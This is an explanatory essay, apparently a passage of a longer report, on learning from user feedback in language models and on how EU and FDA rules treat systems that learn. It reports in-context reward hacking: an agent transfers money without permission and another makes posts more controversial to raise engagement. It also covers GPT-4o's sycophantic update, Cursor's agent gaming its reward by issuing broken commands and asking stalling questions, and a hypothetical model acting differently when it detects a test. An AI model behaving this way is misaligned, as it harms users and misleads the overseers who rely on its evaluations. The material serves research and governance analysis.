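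The loop has the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but a reflection such as "check the drawer before the cupboard" describes a better action instead of giving a score. If the outside signal was only a pass or a fail, the model worked out the advice itself and may have got it wrong. Song and colleagues argue that such mistakes can accumulate across attempts. They found that Reflexion solved 44% of the Game of 24 puzzles, against 90% for their method with numerical rewards. The comparison favours their own method, so we should be a little cautious about the size of the gap.

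When a person writes the feedback, it can contain information the model lacks, but models don't always use it well. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for a concise version of a long explanation. One leading model shortened the explanation, while another replied that it would keep its responses concise from then on but didn't shorten the explanation.

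One study tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems, giving them hints after each wrong answer. A second model wrote the hints. It had the solution but was told not to reveal it, and a check suggested that it revealed the solution in only 0.3% of cases. All four tested models still failed on many problems after several rounds. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash received precise corrections to its mathematics but twice repeated the same wrong answer.

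The researchers then trained models to use hints better, with a method they call reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F). The model attempts a problem, receives hints when it is wrong, and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within a set number of turns. The training algorithm updates the weights in the usual way. After training on mathematics alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash also used hints better in other subjects. Its average score on three kinds of problem rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while training on single answers without hints left it at 31.9%.

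RL2F thus involves two processes that people might call learning from feedback. During training, the reward changes the weights, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with actions that affect later turns. After release, the weights are fixed and a user's hint changes only the context. The name is modelled on RL², which also separates a slow process from a fast one. Klissarov and colleagues say they have not found a way to turn short-term adaptation into lasting knowledge.

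They also ask whether such training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. This worry seems reasonable. The hints in training came from a model that had the correct solution, so following them usually helped, but a user may insist on a wrong answer.

### Pursuing a score in context

Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) described a related risk in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model with fixed weights, acting over several rounds, improves on an objective in a way that causes harm. In one of their examples, a model writes posts for a social network and receives its earlier posts and their popularity in its context. It makes the next posts more controversial, which raises engagement but also toxicity. In another, a model that has to pay a bill finds too little money in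 the account and moves money from a different account without permission.

So behaviour that pursues a score can grow stronger over a conversation or a task without the weights changing. If the earlier posts and their popularity figures are removed from the context, the drift towards controversy should stop, whereas reward hacking learned in training would return in the next conversation.

These examples are weaker evidence of learning from reward. The model had instructions to increase engagement, and its training data contain plenty of evidence that controversy attracts attention, so the figures may have served only as a reminder of the goal. The bank example involves even less learning from reward, since the error message identifies the obstacle and moving money is an obvious way around it. An experimenter could test whether the model learned from the popularity figures by giving dull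 posts the higher figures and seeing whether the model's posts became duller.

### The four tests in a conversation

Adjustment in context passes the trial test when the model receives feedback on its own attempts, as it did in all these experiments. It would fail the test if the user instead pasted in other people's attempts and their scores.

"Wrong", a number and "good job" score an answer without describing a better one, unlike an instruction such as "use metric units". A hint about a faulty step in a proof falls in between. Most useful corrections partly describe a better answer, so much of what people call reinforcement in conversation is closer to teaching by instruction or example.

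The improvement test requires rewards to change the policy, which brings back the objection that a model with fixed weights only applies one unchanging rule to a longer text. Monea and colleagues instead define the new question as the situation and the past attempts as a means of improving the policy. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports this division by treating a prompt and a change of weights as interchangeable ways to adapt a model. It defines converting one into the other as making the two resulting models' answers as similar as possible.

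The objection would also rule out the textbook learner with the levers, whose formula, Q + 0.5(r − Q), never changes. Only its stored estimates do. If we count those estimates as part of the learner, it is hard to see why a record of past rewards couldn't be part of one too. A program that kept the full list of payouts and recalculated Q before every pull would make exactly the same choices. Fixed weights therefore don't rule out reinforcement learning if we consider the model together with its context.

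Whether a particular system improves because of its rewards must therefore be tested by experiment. There is good evidence that it does in classification with meaningless labels and in the Game of 24, but poor evidence for GPT-4 when it is given a plain list of button presses. Even where the rewards help, misleading names can outweigh them.

Whether learning within a conversation passes the delay test depends on the task. Sorting bank questions fails because it is a contextual bandit, where one answer doesn't affect the next question. ScienceWorld passes because earlier actions affect what the model can do later. For example, a model that leaves the cup in the kitchen can't fill it in the bathroom. "In-context reinforcement learning" is an accurate name for some controlled experiments, but it would be misleading for most chats, where users give few scores and many instructions.

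Praise such as "good job" is a score, so it could in principle reinforce an answer within a chat. In experiments by Monea and colleagues, feedback helped when the context contained both right and wrong answers, because it showed which ones to follow. When the context contained only correct examples, the models did very well without praise. Praise therefore seems to help mainly by distinguishing good answers from bad ones, and a user who praises everything gives the model little information.

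Suppose a chatbot gives a distance in kilometres, the user writes "good job", and the user then asks how far Paris is from Lyon. The chatbot will probably answer in kilometres, but it might well have done so without the praise, because its first answer is still in the context. To apply Skinner's criterion, we would have to run the conversation many times with and without the praise, and count how often the second answer was in kilometres. If it was in kilometres more often with the praise, then the praise reinforced the choice of units for as long as it stayed in the context.

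## Which deployed systems keep what their users teach them?

A user's correction or praise stops affecting a chatbot once it leaves the context. A company that wants the effect to last can store notes outside the model, train a later version on logged conversations, or keep updating the deployed model's weights. Companies do all three, but much of the published evidence comes from simulated users. The term "reinforcement learning" describes some of these methods better than others.

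### Notes outside the model

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much a model with fixed weights gains from notes about its own past work. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

In each of 97 tasks, a model worked for a bank and chatted with a customer, played by another model. The first model had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded if it left the bank's database in the right state. Leading models have solved about 25% of the tasks, and only about 40% with the relevant documents already in their context.

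After each conversation, the model received feedback and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations. In one version of the experiment, the feedback was a single bit, success or failure, and after a failure the model could record only what to avoid. In another, the model also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The model went through all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next.

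| Model | Notes | Successful conversations | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
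| Claude Sonnet 5 | Written by Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

The one-bit verdict raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Results did not clearly differ in the first round, when the model solved 6 tasks without notes, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections.

Since the same tasks came back four times, the notes may have just stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved a little differently each time, so the model had to recognise the situation. They add that the notes also helped a model that hadn't written them, but stored answers would do that too. The first round is more informative. By the last tasks in that round, the model had notes on most of the others, yet it did about as well as it would have without them. So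 notes on a task helped when that task returned, but had no measurable effect on different tasks. The researchers suggest this is because the tasks have little in common. A bank whose customers keep asking the same things could still benefit a lot.

The figures are also a best case, because the feedback came from the benchmark's automatic checker and never contained an error. Each version ran only once.

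Whether "reinforcement learning" fits depends on the feedback. Learning from one-bit verdicts passes all four tests if we count the notes as part of the policy, because the model acted, received a score and then did better, and its actions changed the database it worked with later. But the experiment had no version in which the model wrote notes without knowing whether it had succeeded. When Monea and colleagues put past attempts into the context without feedback, accuracy still rose, so the verdicts may explain only part of the improvement. Corrections produced the larger gain, but they fail the scoring test because they show the model the right actions.

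A personal note such as "prefers metric units" is even simpler. The user states a preference and the software saves it, without any trial and error or scoring.

### From chat logs to training data

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, to find out what users write after an answer. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% moved on to a new request. Another 27% asked for the same thing again with added detail, a correction or a complaint, such as "use metric units", and 5% repeated the request without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, about a twentieth of the share that added detail, a correction or a complaint.

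Jin and colleagues turned the complaints into training data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For example, when the user who gets 214 miles asks for metric units, the model answers again with the complaint in its context and produces 344 kilometres. DPO then trains the model on many such pairs of answers, with the new answer counted as the better one. The software also wrote a short description of each user's tastes from past conversations and included it in the context during training.

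The researchers call their approach "reinforcement learning from human interaction", but this version fails the trial test because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. The users had also complained about ChatGPT's answers, while the answers in the training pairs came from Llama. Another version fits the name better because it is close to RLHF. For each request, the model generated 64 answers, a reward model scored them using a description of the user, and the best and worst became a new pair during training.

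OpenAI's o3 then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. But it also reached 46.3% when the researchers had it write new answers from scratch, without the users' complaints, so about 70% of the improvement didn't depend on those complaints.

Filtering had a larger effect. In one comparison, the gain was 23.4 points when a reward model discarded poor examples and 2.5 points without the filter. The raw conversations included low-quality prompts, harmful feedback, and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. A filter makes the training work, but it mostly limits users to teaching the model what an existing reward model already scores highly.

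### Letting the model interpret the complaint

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model's in-context learning, instead of a separate reward model, to work out which parts of an answer the user disliked.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The software now puts the complaint into the context ahead of the answer and computes how probable each token of the old answer would have been. The advantage of token i is

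Aᵢ = log( p(token i | conversation and reply) / p(token i | conversation) )

Suppose the word "water" has a probability of 40% without the complaint in the context and 2% with it. Its advantage is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. If the probability of "YES" rises from 50% to 60%, its advantage is about +0.18. The training algorithm then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, which makes "YES" slightly more likely in such a situation and the unwanted words much less likely. GRPO would have given every token the same advantage.

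Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, on average, this step is the same as training the model to imitate itself as it behaves when the complaint is in its context. The step moves the effect of a message from the context into the weights. If the user's next message is about something else, such as a multiplication, the probabilities hardly change, and neither do the weights.

This is a borderline case of reinforcement learning. The update is standard, and the method passes the trial test if the model trains on replies to its own latest answers. The numbers work as scores, but the user never gave a score, and a reply such as "only yes or no" describes what the answer should have been. The main experiment also used logged answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the model was training on reactions to other models' attempts, which the researchers acknowledge biases the method.

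The gains were mostly modest. After training on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B won 51.9% of comparisons on a standard test of answer quality, up from 49.3%. It also followed exact instructions slightly better. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and lowered its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers cut its score on the quality test from 37.9% to 18.9%. This isn't surprising, since many of the answers came from older models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

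In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether a model improves more if training uses what the user wanted, such as a clarification, as well as whether the feedback was positive or negative. Adding what the user wanted helped on short questions that people had written for a benchmark, but not on longer, more complex ones.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) is more hopeful. It contrasts the usual training, on data that developers prepare in advance, with a cycle in which a model's work for users supplies the data for its next round of training. Wider use would improve the models, since real use offers a virtually unlimited signal. Use does supply plenty of data, but the filtering results suggest that quality is the harder problem, and more conversations bring more bad feedback too.

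### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provides some of the best public evidence on what users can teach a widely used model. It describes a mistaken update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which the company began to release on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions in the model's context to reduce much of the harm quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the old weights, which took about 24 hours.

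OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each, it fine-tuned a model on good answers and then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

The company's account gives no formula for combining these signals, but a made-up example shows how their weights can change which answer training favors. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on the signal from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.58. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

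This matches OpenAI's explanation that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its view an early assessment. It does not report training the same update without the thumbs data. The thumbs data is therefore a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. OpenAI also saw stored memories make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they do so in general.

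Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users' approval was therefore part of both the reward and the check on the result, and such a check is unlikely to reveal that a model has become sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

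"Reinforcement learning" describes this training well, because the model wrote answers, the signals scored them, and the algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. It describes users' experience much less well. Someone who pressed the thumbs-up button in March was presumably rating an earlier version, saw no change as a result, and, along with many others, helped train a later one.

### New weights every two hours

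Cursor, a code editor, has gone much further towards a model that changes while people use it. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

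0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. If the chance is 10%, the average reward is −0.15, and the model should show nothing. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

The policy-gradient step requires suggestions from the current model, so after each change of weights Cursor has to release the new version to its users and collect fresh reactions. In September 2025 each round took between an hour and a half and two hours. Jain notes that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release a new model only every few months.

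By the company's own measurements, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and programmers would accept about 38% of them, which is again about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. On these figures, the model mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

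This is the clearest case of reinforcement learning from users. The model makes its own suggestions, each user reaction becomes a score, and the scores change the policy that the same users get a few hours later. Because one suggestion usually has little effect on the next situation, this is mainly a contextual bandit problem. It is also fairly close to Skinner's experiments with rats. Because the model learns from millions of presses of the Tab key, a single programmer can't teach it much.

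In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent, which carries out longer tasks. According to a summary on the developers' site daily.dev, the company releases a new version every five hours. Users then kept slightly more of the agent's edits, and dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%. The agent also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions to put off making edits. A model can evidently learn to game a reward that comes from real users, just as it can game a faulty software test.

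### When polite users reward failure

Programmers can see a suggestion before they accept it, but many users can't check an assistant's work so easily, and some thank it even when they know it has failed. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a small model trains every night on such reactions.

There were 127 simulated runs, which Kongsilp calls "lives", using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights. Most lasted at least 14 days, and a few lasted a year. Every day the model tried 30 tasks, which in most runs meant buying products from a simulated online shop. A judge then decided which attempts had gone well, and at night the software trained a small set of extra weights to imitate them. With most judges, it also used DPO on pairs of attempts in which the first had failed and the second had done better.

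When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score in the shop rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. The model learned the fairly basic step of making a purchase. At the start, models bought something in only 19% of test tasks, and after two weeks with this judge they did so in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before.

The scores of models that judged their own work rose almost as fast, then fell from an average of 55 on day 7 to 27 on day 14. Kongsilp also let five models judge themselves for a year while seeing the user's reaction. Their scores peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended at 5.

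A separate judge, which read only the request and the user's reaction, did better with users who reacted plainly. With more realistic users, it scored politeness as approval. In one life, the model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The judge gave this the top score. In three of the five lives with this judge, the model learned from one to three such reactions on the first night, fell to scores of 0 to 3 the next day, and never recovered.

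Across 97 shopping lives, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons in the first 14 days tended to have lower scores at the end of that period. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Kongsilp admits that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures, which raises the share. The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 lives that relied on a separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and its model had never learned anything.

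Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict. Four of its five lives stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. Clear verdicts were rare, so these models had only about two lessons a day. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, for unknown reasons.

The same judge did badly in a customer-service test where customers couldn't see the database, so they didn't know whether the agent had done what they asked. It recognized their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% over 30 days of learning from those conversations. The failures don't explain the whole drop, because the same model also fell to 13% when it learned only from real successes. About three quarters of those successes came from airline bookings, and the model got worse at other kinds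 of task. On airline tasks, models that learned from real successes ended at a 35% success rate, compared with 2% for models that learned from failed conversations in which customers thanked the agent.

The nightly loop resembles what Samineni and colleagues called filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model makes its own attempts and a judge scores them, so the loop passes the trial and scoring tests. Whether it passes the improvement test depends on the judge. In the customer-service test, the model was trained on whatever customers had thanked it for, and the training made it worse at the job.

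All the users were simulated, Kongsilp designed the shoppers, and the models were tiny by current standards. Larger models may judge their own work better. But even a model that reads users' reactions perfectly can't learn from them something the users didn't know. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because politeness doesn't affect these actions. Cursor already bases its reward on users' actions, though a programmer can accept a suggestion and find the bug a week later.

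### Eight methods on one model

Experiments on notes and experiments on weights are hard to compare because they usually involve different models and tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) applied eight methods mainly to one model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it in stages to see what it gained and lost at each stage. Two of the methods rewrote the model's instructions or kept a list of lessons in its context. Four, including GRPO and ordinary fine-tuning, changed all its weights. One compressed a context into a small extra component, and another adjusted some weights for a single input and then reset them.

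The methods that changed only the context produced quick gains that soon disappeared. When the stages were three unrelated subjects, GEPA, which repeatedly revises the instructions, improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain was gone after the next stage, on biology. Only one method, a form of fine-tuning that also pulls the model towards its previous version, ended at or above the starting score in all three subjects.

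That pull was a handicap when facts changed. The researchers tested 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, along with facts that had stayed the same. With the same cautious fine-tuning, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. GEPA learned the new facts best but lost some old ones. GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, gained only 1.6 points on average, but it was the only one of the methods that changed all the weights to improve on new facts without getting worse on old ones.

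GRPO did poorly when the reward was noisy. The task was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, which is largely luck. Accuracy fell for both past and future years, presumably because the algorithm often reinforced bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer. The cautious fine-tuning reached about 62% on future years. Users' reactions are noisy too, so reinforcement learning on them could have the same problem.

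The researchers conclude that changing the context alone is not enough in most of these situations. This conclusion is probably too strong. Their two context methods put all the lessons into one set of instructions, so a revision for biology could make the advice on finance worse. None of the eight kept a large store of separate notes and looked up only the relevant ones, as Spark does. The researchers also tested a small model without its reasoning mode, and they say that larger or reasoning models may behave differently.

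### Longer contexts or new weights

Lambert expects better versions of today's fixed-weight systems to become indistinguishable from continual learners, while Sutton and Javed think an agent has to keep updating itself. The experiments with users add practical arguments to both sides.

Keeping lessons as notes in the context takes fewer resources than storing them in the weights. Tablan and colleagues point out that every change of weights needs computing equipment, risks damaging other skills, and requires a new round of evaluation and safety tests. Notes avoid most of this, and a company can keep them when it switches to another model. Notes are also easier to repair, because someone can delete a bad rule. In Kongsilp's experiments, a model that learned on the first night from a single example of politely giving up was still at zero 60 days later.

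A longer context doesn't guarantee that the model will use what is in it. Even with the relevant policy documents in their context, the best models failed at about 60% of the banking tasks. Software that condenses a long history to make room can also lose much of it. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana, who found that condensing lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some rules about how the model should behave.

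Kleine Buening and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and updated a model's weights after each of the user's replies. A judge preferred the updated model's answers to the original's over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and over 95% after 200. The updated model matched, and sometimes beat, the original with a full description of the user's tastes in its context. When the user's tastes reversed, the model soon adapted.

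That result favors changing weights, but only for matters of style, and the description in the context contained no examples of answers the user had liked. The method also carries the risk that OpenAI ran into. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to make the model unsafe, so a persistent user could train away the model's limits. The damage would affect only that user if each user had their own set of weights, but it could reach everyone if the weights were shared, as they are at Cursor.

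## What depends on whether it is called learning?

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for AI systems that continue to learn after release, so a company choosing between storing notes and updating weights has to consider whether a product with a memory counts as one of them. The answer also affects how long a safety test remains valid and what users can expect when they correct a chatbot or confide in it.

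### Adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, infers from its input how to generate outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, explains adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use".

The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) confirm. A chatbot with fixed weights is therefore an AI system whether or not it learns from its users. The classification also doesn't depend on whether RLHF is really reinforcement learning. The guidelines describe reinforcement learning much as the textbook does, but they list it with supervised learning as one of several techniques that qualify.

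According to the guidelines, an adapted system may give different results for the same inputs. Whether a chatbot with a memory does this depends on what counts as its input. Suppose a chatbot once gave a distance in miles, but now has the note "prefers metric units" and answers the same question in kilometres. The same input has given a different result if only the user's message counts as input, but if the whole context counts, then the input has changed rather than the system, because the context now includes the note.

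Counting only the message seems the better reading, because the Act regulates whole systems, and the software that stores and fetches the notes is part of the system. But this is an interpretation, and even the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Feedback loops and planned changes

The word "learn" matters more in the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices and AI that selects job applicants. A chatbot is not normally high-risk. But a company that uses one to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, as Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). He wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own.

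Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service" to remove, or at least minimise, the risk that a system's biased outputs will affect its later input. The Act calls these effects feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such loops as one reason why the data a model receives in use can come to differ from its training data.

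A memory can create a feedback loop without any change to the model's weights. Suppose a hiring tool ranks an applicant who took a career break low, stores the note "career break: weak candidate", and retrieves the note when it assesses the next such applicant. A biased output has become an input, which is the risk Article 15 describes.

Whether the article applies still depends on whether the tool "continues to learn". Recital 128 puts "learn" in quotation marks and explains it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Recital 155, as reproduced on the website AI Act Explorer, also puts the word in quotation marks. The explanation fits a tool that writes its own notes, but it fits less well when a recruiter types "must have a driving licence" into a settings page, because that change is not automatic.

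A company could argue for a narrower reading, in which its tool works exactly as before and only has more data to look up. The words can be read that way, but doing so would exempt a tool from the rule on feedback loops merely because it stores its lessons in a text file. Given the purpose of the rule, the broader reading seems more likely to be right.

Other EU texts don't help much, because they use "learn" loosely. The Commission's guidelines describe expert systems, whose rules people write by hand, as systems that "learn from knowledge".

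*Article 43* requires providers to put a high-risk system through a new assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after release. For systems that continue to learn, an exception covers changes that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and recorded in the technical documentation. Schnurr thinks that changes in performance from user feedback can qualify if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of that assessment.

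This exception probably matters less for a memory than it first seems to. The Act generally defines a modification as substantial only if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A provider that described the memory and its limits at the start can therefore make much the same case against a new assessment, whether or not the memory counts as learning. If the provider adds a memory later, it may need a new assessment either way.

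A modification can also leave the weights unchanged. Schnurr lists new data sources and revised instructions to the model, along with fine-tuning, among the changes that could affect compliance. In one of his examples, a retailer's staff use the vendor's menu to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Changing these settings isn't learning, but it can still have legal consequences. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

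### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left the wording discussed here unchanged.

The definition of an AI system has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little effect yet, because the assessment it requires checks requirements that do not apply until 2027 or 2028.

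The Omnibus also keeps a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. They come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. How this applies to systems that learn is also a matter of interpretation. Suppose a company releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and the tool then learns from its users for five years. Its design probably hasn't changed if the learning mechanism was there from the start and works as planned. Adding a memory to a tool that had none looks much more like a design change.

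### The American approach to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates changes to AI in medical devices without first asking whether the software learns. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the modifications it plans, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned modifications without a new submission for each.

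For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new machines. The plan would specify the new data, the tests, and the accuracy each version must reach before hospitals get it. According to RegDesk, a consultancy that summarised the guidance before it was final, a plan should also state whether software makes the changes automatically or people take part.

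The EU's exception and the FDA's plans both reward manufacturers for describing changes in advance. But the FDA reviews the plan, whereas the EU leaves the assessment of hiring tools, and of most other uses it lists as high-risk, to their providers. The FDA's approach has the advantage that a manufacturer gains nothing by calling retraining "learning" or "maintenance", because it must describe the same modifications either way. It may still be unclear whether a note about one patient is a modification of the device or just part of that patient's record.

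Under either system, the statement that a product "learns" is of little use to a regulator. The regulator needs to know whether the weights, notes or settings can change, and how long a change lasts. It also needs to know whether a change in one hospital affects patients in others, and how the provider would reverse it.

### When a safety test expires

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that current safety testing depends on fixed weights. Test results describe the model people use until the next version comes out, but only if its weights stay fixed. If the weights change during use, people soon have a model that nobody has tested.

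The argument uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. CodeBot passes its tests before release but can then drift in several ways, even without an attacker. As security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, it gets better at exploiting them. Programmers object, usually with good reason, when it refuses a request, so training that favours satisfied users makes it refuse less often. It might also become more cautious whenever a request looks like a test, which would make later tests misleading. Because the updates change the same weights that store its safety training, it could also forget some of that training.

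Testing the model repeatedly would help, but a model that learns from every interaction could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference keynote by scychan, points out that many alignment methods also assume a single, unchanging base model.

CodeBot has a real parallel. In 2025 Cursor was already releasing 12 to 16 new versions of its Tab model a day. Each version is a fixed set of weights, so Cursor can run quick automatic tests on it. But experts who probe a model for dangerous abilities could not finish their work in the roughly two hours between releases. The risk is limited because Tab only suggests edits to code. The same schedule would be much more worrying for a general-purpose model that can carry out long tasks alone.

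### Is memory different in kind?

According to the initiative, the Oxford argument does not apply to memory. Someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The initiative compares the first to fixing a reference and the second to performing brain surgery.

The point about repairs is a good one, but the test results may no longer be valid. The initiative defines continual learning as a setting in which a model updates its behaviour over time, and a stored note changes behaviour too. An assistant that stores the note "works in computer security, so requests for attack code are legitimate" may agree to requests it refused when its memory was empty.

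Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers find an assistant complies with 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests when its memory is empty, and 50 in 1,000 when its memory contains a note like this one. If a tenth of dangerous requests come from users with such a note, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 in 1,000, almost six times what the testers found, even though the weights are the ones they tested. OpenAI saw stored memories increase GPT-4o's flattery in some cases, which is a little real evidence that memory can make a model behave worse.

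Testers should fill the memory with troublesome notes before release, just as they already try troublesome prompts. Fixed weights have an advantage here, because results for a particular set of weights and notes stay valid for that combination, while nobody can test weights that don't exist yet. But users will produce far more combinations of notes than anyone can try, so the tests can only cover a sample.

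The gap between undoing a weight update and deleting a note is also smaller than the comparison with brain surgery suggests. A company can save a copy of the weights before each update and go back to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but this removes the good lessons learned since then along with the bad one. Deleting a note is more precise, but someone has to find the right note first, and the deletion does not reverse anything the assistant has already done. It also leaves in place any later notes based on the first one, and any effects on a later model trained on the conversations.

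A test can go out of date even when the tested system has neither learned nor stored anything. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risks of surgery and another uses them to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates that differ from those its maker tested it with, and it may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

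Memory and weight changes differ in degree. Weight changes are harder to inspect and to remove selectively, and they affect every user who shares the weights. But testers who only check whether the weights are fixed will miss other ways their results can go out of date.

### Limits on drift

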